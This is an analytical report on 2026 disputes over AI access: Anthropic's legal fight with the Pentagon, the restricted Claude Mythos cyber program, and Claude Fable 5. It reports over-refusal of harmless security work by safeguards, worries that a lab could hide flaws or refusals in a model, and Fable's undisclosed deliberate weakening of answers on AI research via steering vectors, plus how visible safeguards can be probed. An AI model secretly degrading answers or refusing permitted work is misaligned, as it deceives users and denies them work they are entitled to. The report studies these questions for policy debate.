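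The total measures money spent on showing ads, not on making them, and a campaign can choose from many image and video generators whose makers allow political work, so it doesn't prove that anyone broke a lab's rules. But it shows how little one lab's ban on campaigning can achieve. OpenAI's rule stopped a startup whose bot had attracted a national newspaper's attention, but it can't have much effect on an ad agency that uses other tools.

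### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was happy with Claude before its dispute with Anthropic. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser rules than ordinary customers get. By January 2026, those rules allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

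Two bans remained throughout, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that the AI could use to pick out and attack a target with no human decision. Both bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using the model. The Pentagon did not treat the bans as a danger at the time, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

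That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

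Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

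Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Many organizations that had no part in the dispute then lost the use of Claude. The Treasury, the personnel office and the housing finance agency all stopped using it, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause agency-funded work that relied on it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company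 estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two labels

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. Both require a written finding that the action is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but they define the risk differently.

Section 3252, a provision of military procurement law, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed it out of concern that a global technology industry had left the military open to attacks through its suppliers. Anthropic challenged its label under this provision in federal court in San Francisco.

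**The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** (the 2018 act) covers the risk that "any person" may do such things, or "otherwise manipulate" a product to surveil, deny or disrupt its use. The agency must normally notify the supplier first, but may delay the notice in urgent cases. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a decision under this act.

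### The California ruling: punishment for criticism

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway.

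The government didn't contest the second element, so the argument was mostly about motive. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and ideology. In the four-page memorandum justifying the label, Under Secretary Emil Michael blamed the company for its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had just threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the label was final, to say the two sides were very close to a deal. By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

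The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because another government filing described a worry that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so signing it would not have spared the company. That inference seems a bit too quick, because the refusal could have been what first made the Pentagon doubt Anthropic. A more persuasive argument is that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without any complaint about trust.

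Lin also ruled against the government on other grounds:

- Anthropic got no warning of the reasons for the label and no chance to answer them beforehand, which violated its right to due process.
- Section 3252 concerns hidden sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its position openly.
- The Pentagon never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered.
- Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid military contractors to do business with Anthropic, and the government conceded this.

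Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his authority. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

### The Washington ruling: refusal of a contract

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the label under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against court interference in military supply during an active conflict. On 25 September, they upheld the label two to one.

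In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad.

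The two courts treated these incidents very differently. The refusals Lin discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny's summary of the ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), describes media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the label, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

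Most of the legal disagreement concerns the word "manipulate". The majority gave it a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control something skilfully. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains and criticizes this reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On the neutral reading, a company manipulates its product whenever it designs the product to refuse something, whatever its motives. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

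The majority rejected the retaliation claim based on the timeline, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. On due process, the judges thought that the need for speed justified giving notice afterward, and that Anthropic had since had a fair chance to respond.

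The timing doesn't show which court is right about motive, because Anthropic refused the contract and criticized the government in the same public statement. The Pentagon's tolerance of Amodei's earlier essays supports the majority, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin. The breadth of the response also supports Lin, since a worry about weapons systems doesn't explain why the housing agency had to stop using Claude. But the government-wide ban was at issue only in the California case. The Pentagon may well have dropped Claude over the contract, with the president and Hegseth adding the wider ban as punishment.

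The two rulings can stand together for now. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The label under that section is void, but the label under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this, and the government dropped the argument. Anthropic hands a finished Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or its main contractor. After that, the model doesn't change and Anthropic cannot access it. Windsurf, by contrast, bought a service that Anthropic could cut off from its own servers.

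The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to refuse certain military tasks, or hide a flaw in it. Lin pointed out that any other lab could do the same, that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new version, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The appeals judges replied that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

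The judges are right that an old model loses its value quickly, as the turnover on OpenRouter suggests. A buyer who needs the latest model must keep trusting the lab that trains it, even if the buyer holds a copy that nobody can switch off. This applies to every lab, so it is a reason to test all new models carefully but not by itself a reason to exclude Anthropic. A lab that announces its limits in advance is probably easier to plan around than one that doesn't disclose them.

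### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the wording of the 2018 act alone, so she did not reach the free-speech question. The act lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson concluded that "manipulate" must mean something similarly deceptive. Otherwise, any contractor willing to enforce a license term the Pentagon dislikes would become a security risk. Henderson also warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

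Each side has a fair point about the text. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 act says "any person", which suggests Congress wanted the newer law to reach further. But applying a law to openly stated contract terms is very different from applying it to sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

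Anthropic's simplest argument, made by its lawyer Kelly Dunbar at the May hearing, was that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The best reply is that contractors might still build Claude into the products they sell to the military. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use. Lin had found that Michael's memorandum never raised the contractor problem and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with it.

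On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the petition's four arguments:

1. The majority's reading gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
2. Hegseth skipped the required notice on the strength of one sentence about urgency, and the judges wrongly treated this as harmless.
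3. An American company with a good record now gets less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organization.
4. The judges overlooked Hegseth's own words as evidence of retaliation.

On 20 November, before the full court had decided whether to take the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

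### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argues on grounds of democratic accountability that voters choose the president, nobody elected Amodei, and a military cannot run operations that depend on a supplier's approval. Michael offered some evidence that operations could have depended on Anthropic's approval. He stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. A commander can plan around a fixed ban, but having to call for permission would give the company a part in the operation. Amodei said that the government makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

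The accountability argument is weaker than it looks, because the contract clause would not have let voters decide the question. "All lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, and Anthropic's complaint was that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Congress could settle the matter by explicitly allowing or forbidding these uses. Until it does, the limits come from either a company's contract or the executive branch's own judgment.

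Anthropic argues that a supplier may decline work it thinks wrong or unsafe, just as a customer may shop elsewhere. That is convincing as long as the customer can shop elsewhere. Hegseth said the Pentagon could, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the military on the day Trump cut Anthropic off. It is less clear that customers can find the newest abilities elsewhere. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos while the government was still defending the label in court. If one lab has a model that nobody can match, its refusal looks more like the veto Hegseth described.

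Neither side answers to the people most affected, which is also a problem for both positions. Americans whose records an AI system might search can vote but can't see the contract. Foreign civilians whom an autonomous weapon might mistake for a target can do neither. The lawsuits could not represent either group directly, because they were about Anthropic's rights and the secretary's powers.

A usage policy gives these people only weak protection because the lab can change it. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations, and it relaxed its campaigning rules after users complained. New Hampshire's voters also had no say in whether they could talk to Dean.Bot.

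The disputes ended differently mainly because the Pentagon had far more power than Delphi. Delphi had no leverage over OpenAI and gave in at once, while the Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic and did so. Anthropic's refusal is therefore a partial exception to the pattern in the coding disputes, where labs mostly cut off customers that had little to offer in return.

| Dispute | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Substitute |
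|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot, January 2024 | OpenAI | Campaigning; impersonation without consent | None reported | Open-source models, which the bot used briefly |
| Anthropic's two bans, from autumn 2025 | Anthropic | Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons; outdated surveillance law | Months of negotiation | Other labs' models, with Anthropic's help in switching |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, February 2026 | President Trump and Secretary Hegseth | Risk that Anthropic would restrict or alter Claude | Three-day ultimatum; formal reasons came later | Other labs' models for agencies, some of which lost Claude at once; private customers for Anthropic |

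## Claude Mythos, 2026: a model only chosen organizations may use

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could at least turn to other labs. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it considered too good at hacking to sell openly. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing and had no plans for a general release.

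Windsurf had lost a model it was already using, but the companies outside Glasswing had never had Mythos, so nothing they sold stopped working. They risked falling behind competitors inside the program.

### The hacking ability behind the decision

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at both. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

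Anthropic described three examples of security flaws that the software's makers had since fixed. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

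OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same choice two months earlier. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it classed as "high-capability" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI sold the model despite that label, while Anthropic decided that Mythos needed better safeguards than any Anthropic had.

### Who got in, and how

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at launch: the big cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per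 million output tokens.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access around this time (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

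A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version that passed risky requests to a weaker model, and moved Glasswing members to the unrestricted Mythos 5. There was still no formal way to apply for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

That changed on 6 October, when Anthropic opened applications for Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

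- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins, analyzing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorized attacks on a company's own or a client's systems, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 people.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorized attacks on systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government and allows up to 25 people. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

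The tiers differ a lot in how much they block. Anthropic tested them on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, which simulates complete attacks, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

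These tasks imitate attackers, so defenders may not need most of them. But Anthropic concedes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity work, including some that is harmless.

### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers three versions of GPT-5.5. Everyone gets the default version. Vetted defenders get one that refuses less often, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least. OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May for people who protect critical infrastructure.

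OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix works. The default model flags the chat as a possible security risk and suggests applying to the program.

At first, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only its help with hacking, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for every purpose, so even a hospital that wanted a better model for summarizing records couldn't use it. In June, Anthropic adopted something close to OpenAI's design, with Fable for the public and Mythos for approved users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

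Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to a source in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber was about as capable as Mythos. So within a month of the Glasswing launch, an approved defender had two suppliers, while a company that neither lab approved could use neither model.

### How much more dangerous was it?

When a lab restricts a model because it is dangerous, it also limits outsiders' access to evidence of that danger. Outsiders at first had difficulty checking Anthropic's claims because they couldn't use the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who suspected hype and complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself".

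The UK government's AI Security Institute was able to test Mythos. It found that Mythos outperformed earlier models, with the biggest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group treated exploiting flaws and finding them as separate questions and reached a different answer to each.

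Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests. In one of the UK institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

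The interval is wide, and a three-month lead would be a much weaker reason to keep a model from the public than a thirteen-month lead. But even the low end puts Mythos ahead of the extrapolated trend.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools.

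Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. This advantage is less dramatic than the one Anthropic announced, but it could still save defenders a lot of work. The finding also suggests that a security firm whose business is finding flaws lost less by being left out of Glasswing than the publicity implied. A firm that tests clients' defenses by attacking them lost more.

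### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos is that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get a similar tool. In June, it expected many other labs to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. If that is right, an open release in April would have given attackers such a tool months earlier, and the defenders who could do the most good with early access were those whose software everyone else relies on.

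The benefit depends on how many flaws people fix. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

Few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger are recorded as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. In early November the ledger held 5,276 distinct, valid flaws, of which 217, or about 4%, were fixed. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, while only 15 entries were newly marked as fixed.

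Garrity's count probably makes the program look worse than it was. The ledger seems to track flaws that Anthropic reports to other people's projects, so a bank that fixed its own software wouldn't appear in it. But a head start should matter most for open-source software, because many companies build on it and few people maintain it. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. By early November he had checked 34, and 19 of those weren't flaws. Anthropic had begun sending unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which may explain why the false alarms got worse.

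Garrity also found in September that attackers had used only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. This could mean either that most of the flaws weren't worth attacking or that defenders fixed them in time.

Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Flaws had become easy to find but were still hard to check and repair. This somewhat weakens the argument for a small program. If repairs are the bottleneck, more people with access to a good model could help write them, and the April program had room for only about 50 organizations. But because repairs were slow, a public release would have exposed many unfixed flaws at once.

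### Why the same restriction can serve safety and profit

Either safety or profit alone might have led a lab to launch Glasswing. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool away from criminals and gives the lab something scarce to offer large customers. Axios calls this the best of both worlds for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Several of the chosen partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with many companies that weren't chosen. Anthropic said that many partners had already used Mythos for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so rivals that first learned of the model that day were already behind. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks.

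Anthropic also has its own security product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. On 21 August, Anthropic let its large business customers run those scans on Mythos 5. It said that partners' products would get the model soon and that other security companies could register their interest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is safer because someone who talks to Mythos directly can try to steer it towards an attack, while someone who receives only a list of suggested repairs can't. That is a good reason to put Mythos inside products before selling it directly. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's own product went first, although it is normal for a company to test a new arrangement on its own product.

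Some critics think the safety argument is mostly a pretext. *AI Waves 13* (Nazaré Ventures, 2026) calls safety "an awfully convenient illusion behind which to hide" for a lab that really wants to protect its competitive advantage. Nazaré has an interest here, since its portfolio includes companies that promote open AI development. Its strongest evidence concerns Fable's limits on copying Claude and on AI research, not the cybersecurity limits, which it accepts are about safety.

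Anthropic's conduct somewhat supports the safety explanation. It gave access to Google, which sells a rival model, and widened access as its safeguards improved. A lab that wanted only to favor its friends would have had little reason to do either. But Google is also a big cloud seller of Claude, so Anthropic could not easily have left it out.

### Two measures of a restricted release

Besanson, whose model of degraded service came up in the Windsurf case, also has a way to measure restricted releases. It uses two numbers between 0 and 1:

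- **The ability gap** is how far the public model falls short of the restricted one: (restricted score − public score) ÷ restricted score.
- **The excluded share** is the fraction of the lab's paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

In Besanson's model, a lab's commercial gain from the restriction rises with either number as long as the other is above zero. The lab's own app and its partners' apps get better, the excluded apps don't, and customers switch to the better ones. This assumes that the lab has an app in the same market that uses the restricted model. Anthropic was barely in the security business in April, so Besanson's model fits the period after August better than it fits the launch.

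Besanson estimates the ability gap for Mythos Preview in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40. Nazaré cites later scores on Anthropic's own test of 78 for Mythos 5 and 40 for Opus 4.8, a gap of (78 − 40) ÷ 78, or about 0.49. By the autumn the gap depended mostly on safeguards. Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 simulated attacks for a customer with Red Team Access and none for a customer without approval, a gap of 1 even though both used the same model.

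Besanson sets the excluded share at 0.95, based on about 12 partners. That figure is too low if it covers all paying customers. Besanson's source table lists more than 300,000 business customers, and approving 12 out of 300,000 would give an excluded share of 0.99996. A share of 0.95 would require 15,000 approved organizations.

Both counts need correcting as well. The 12 names on Anthropic's launch list include Anthropic itself, and they leave out the 40-odd other organizations that got access the same day. The customer figure dates from October 2025, and Anthropic grew very quickly afterwards. With those caveats, the share works out as follows:

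| Date | Approved organizations | Excluded share of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 50 | 0.9998 |
| June 2026 | About 200 | 0.9993 |

A larger customer base would push both numbers closer to 1. Axios put the June total at more than 200 approved organizations, but the share would fall below 0.999 only if there were more than 300.

The correction doesn't change Besanson's conclusion. Besanson multiplies the two measures and looks more closely at any release that scores above 0.2. With an excluded share of 0.95 the product is 0.24 to 0.38, and with 0.999 it is 0.25 to 0.40. But the excluded share is a poor measure of progress, because by the real counts it hardly changed when Anthropic quadrupled the size of the program.

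The measure also counts a bakery that uses Claude to write emails as an excluded customer. A better measure would count only those with a legitimate need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. On the lowest reading of that, 200,000, about 99.9% of those with a need still had no access.

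Even so, Besanson accepts that the restriction can benefit society if open release would do a lot of damage and the restriction prevents much of it, and judged in April that Glasswing met the conditions for a genuine safety measure. How much damage the restriction prevents depends partly on whether the model stays with the approved users. Early reports of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems put that in doubt. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* says they led to an investigation.

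### Criteria, review and appeal

The five-person security firm from the start of this report had no realistic chance of getting Mythos in April, because an attack on its code would not affect 100 million people. Foreign organizations were also at a disadvantage, since every named launch partner was American. After the US government forced the withdrawal of Mythos 5 in June, the model returned first to a set of US organizations.

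The firm's position has improved a lot since October. It would apply for Defense Access, confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys at least every seven days, and wait about two days. Using Mythos in a product for customers would then need separate approval, which takes about a week. Anthropic allows this if customers can't give the model instructions or see its raw output, and the firm's tool could probably qualify. If customers could chat with the model, the firm couldn't apply yet.

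Red Team Access is harder for a small firm to get. Without industry credentials, it must have been registered for a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show evidence of recent client work. Decisions are supposed to take two weeks, but reviews are running late because of high demand. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier, however good their record.

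These rules are a big improvement on lobbying because applicants can see what evidence to bring, but they offer little protection after a refusal. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic is still the reviewer, and neither the published criteria nor the reapplication process provides an independent body to appeal to. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

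The US government's role in the top tier adds a second party that can refuse access, but it does not replace an appeals process. A European company that tests power grids might reasonably wonder how the US government will weigh its application. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, though Anthropic did not propose that.

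| Release | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Hacking ability too dangerous without better safeguards | None for those left out; many partners had used it for weeks | Public models for finding flaws; from May, GPT-5.5-Cyber for users OpenAI approved |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | OpenAI | Keep advanced hacking help with verified defenders | None reported | Default GPT-5.5 with more refusals; Mythos for Glasswing members |
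| Mythos 5.1 and later, from October 2026 | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Same abilities help defenders and attackers | Published rules; decisions in about two days to two weeks for the lower tiers | Public Claude models that block most security work; OpenAI's vetted program |

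## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: hidden limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, with a hidden limit. If customers asked for help building a frontier language model, Fable would answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful without telling them. Companies outside Project Glasswing, by contrast, had known they were missing something. Anthropic disclosed the limit in one passage of Fable's 319-page system card, a safety document, and stopped hiding it from customers within about two days.

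### Open and hidden limits in one release

Some of Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

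Anthropic treated requests about AI development differently. It replaced the original passage on this limit when it revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June, but Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes the passage at length. The limit covered "frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic's examples were the design of AI chips, software that spreads training over many machines, and pretraining pipelines, which feed a model text in the first stage of training.

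Anthropic would weaken Fable itself on these requests rather than hand them to another model. It named some possible methods without going into detail. It could change the text of a request before the model read it, or add "steering vectors", patterns of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone. The passage gives no figure for how much worse the answers would be. In the revised card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which it monitored as possible distress in the model. It found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

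The original passage rules out a switch to another model, which came only with the later, disclosed version. Some press accounts get this wrong, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which describes Fable as silently defaulting to a less capable model.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The affected share could be much higher within those organizations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, and at ten times the average the minimum would be about 3%.

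### The backlash and the reversal

The passage drew angry responses within hours, many of them collected in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried to do the same.

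On 10 June, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limit. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard because they can see from each notice which wording triggered it, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be much narrower, which let Anthropic release Fable quickly with few false alarms. The company warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests.

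The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but thinks Anthropic should have known better. In thezvi's view, a visible limit would do less harm even if it affected ten times as many requests, since the worst outcome would be an answer from Opus 4.8, which is still a good model. A hidden limit also harms users whose requests it never affects, because anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. Lambert responds in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a company with firm safety standards would not have released the model until this safeguard was ready.

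Lambert is more convincing on this point. The concern about reckless developers may explain why Anthropic wanted a limit, but Anthropic says it hid the limit to launch sooner. It could have waited a few weeks or launched with a clumsy visible filter, as it did for biology.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place, although Willison wanted the company to drop it entirely. The restriction is also backed by a contractual ban on competing models, which came up in the xAI dispute. Anthropic called such bans standard across the industry.

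A contract ban and a classifier don't catch the same people, because the ban depends on what a customer does with Claude's answers, while the classifier has to judge from the request. A university group that trains a small model for a class probably isn't competing with Anthropic, but its questions about splitting the work between machines could look much like a rival lab's. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier. The contract does little to stop someone who is willing to break it, as the allegations that xAI kept training on Claude's answers suggest.

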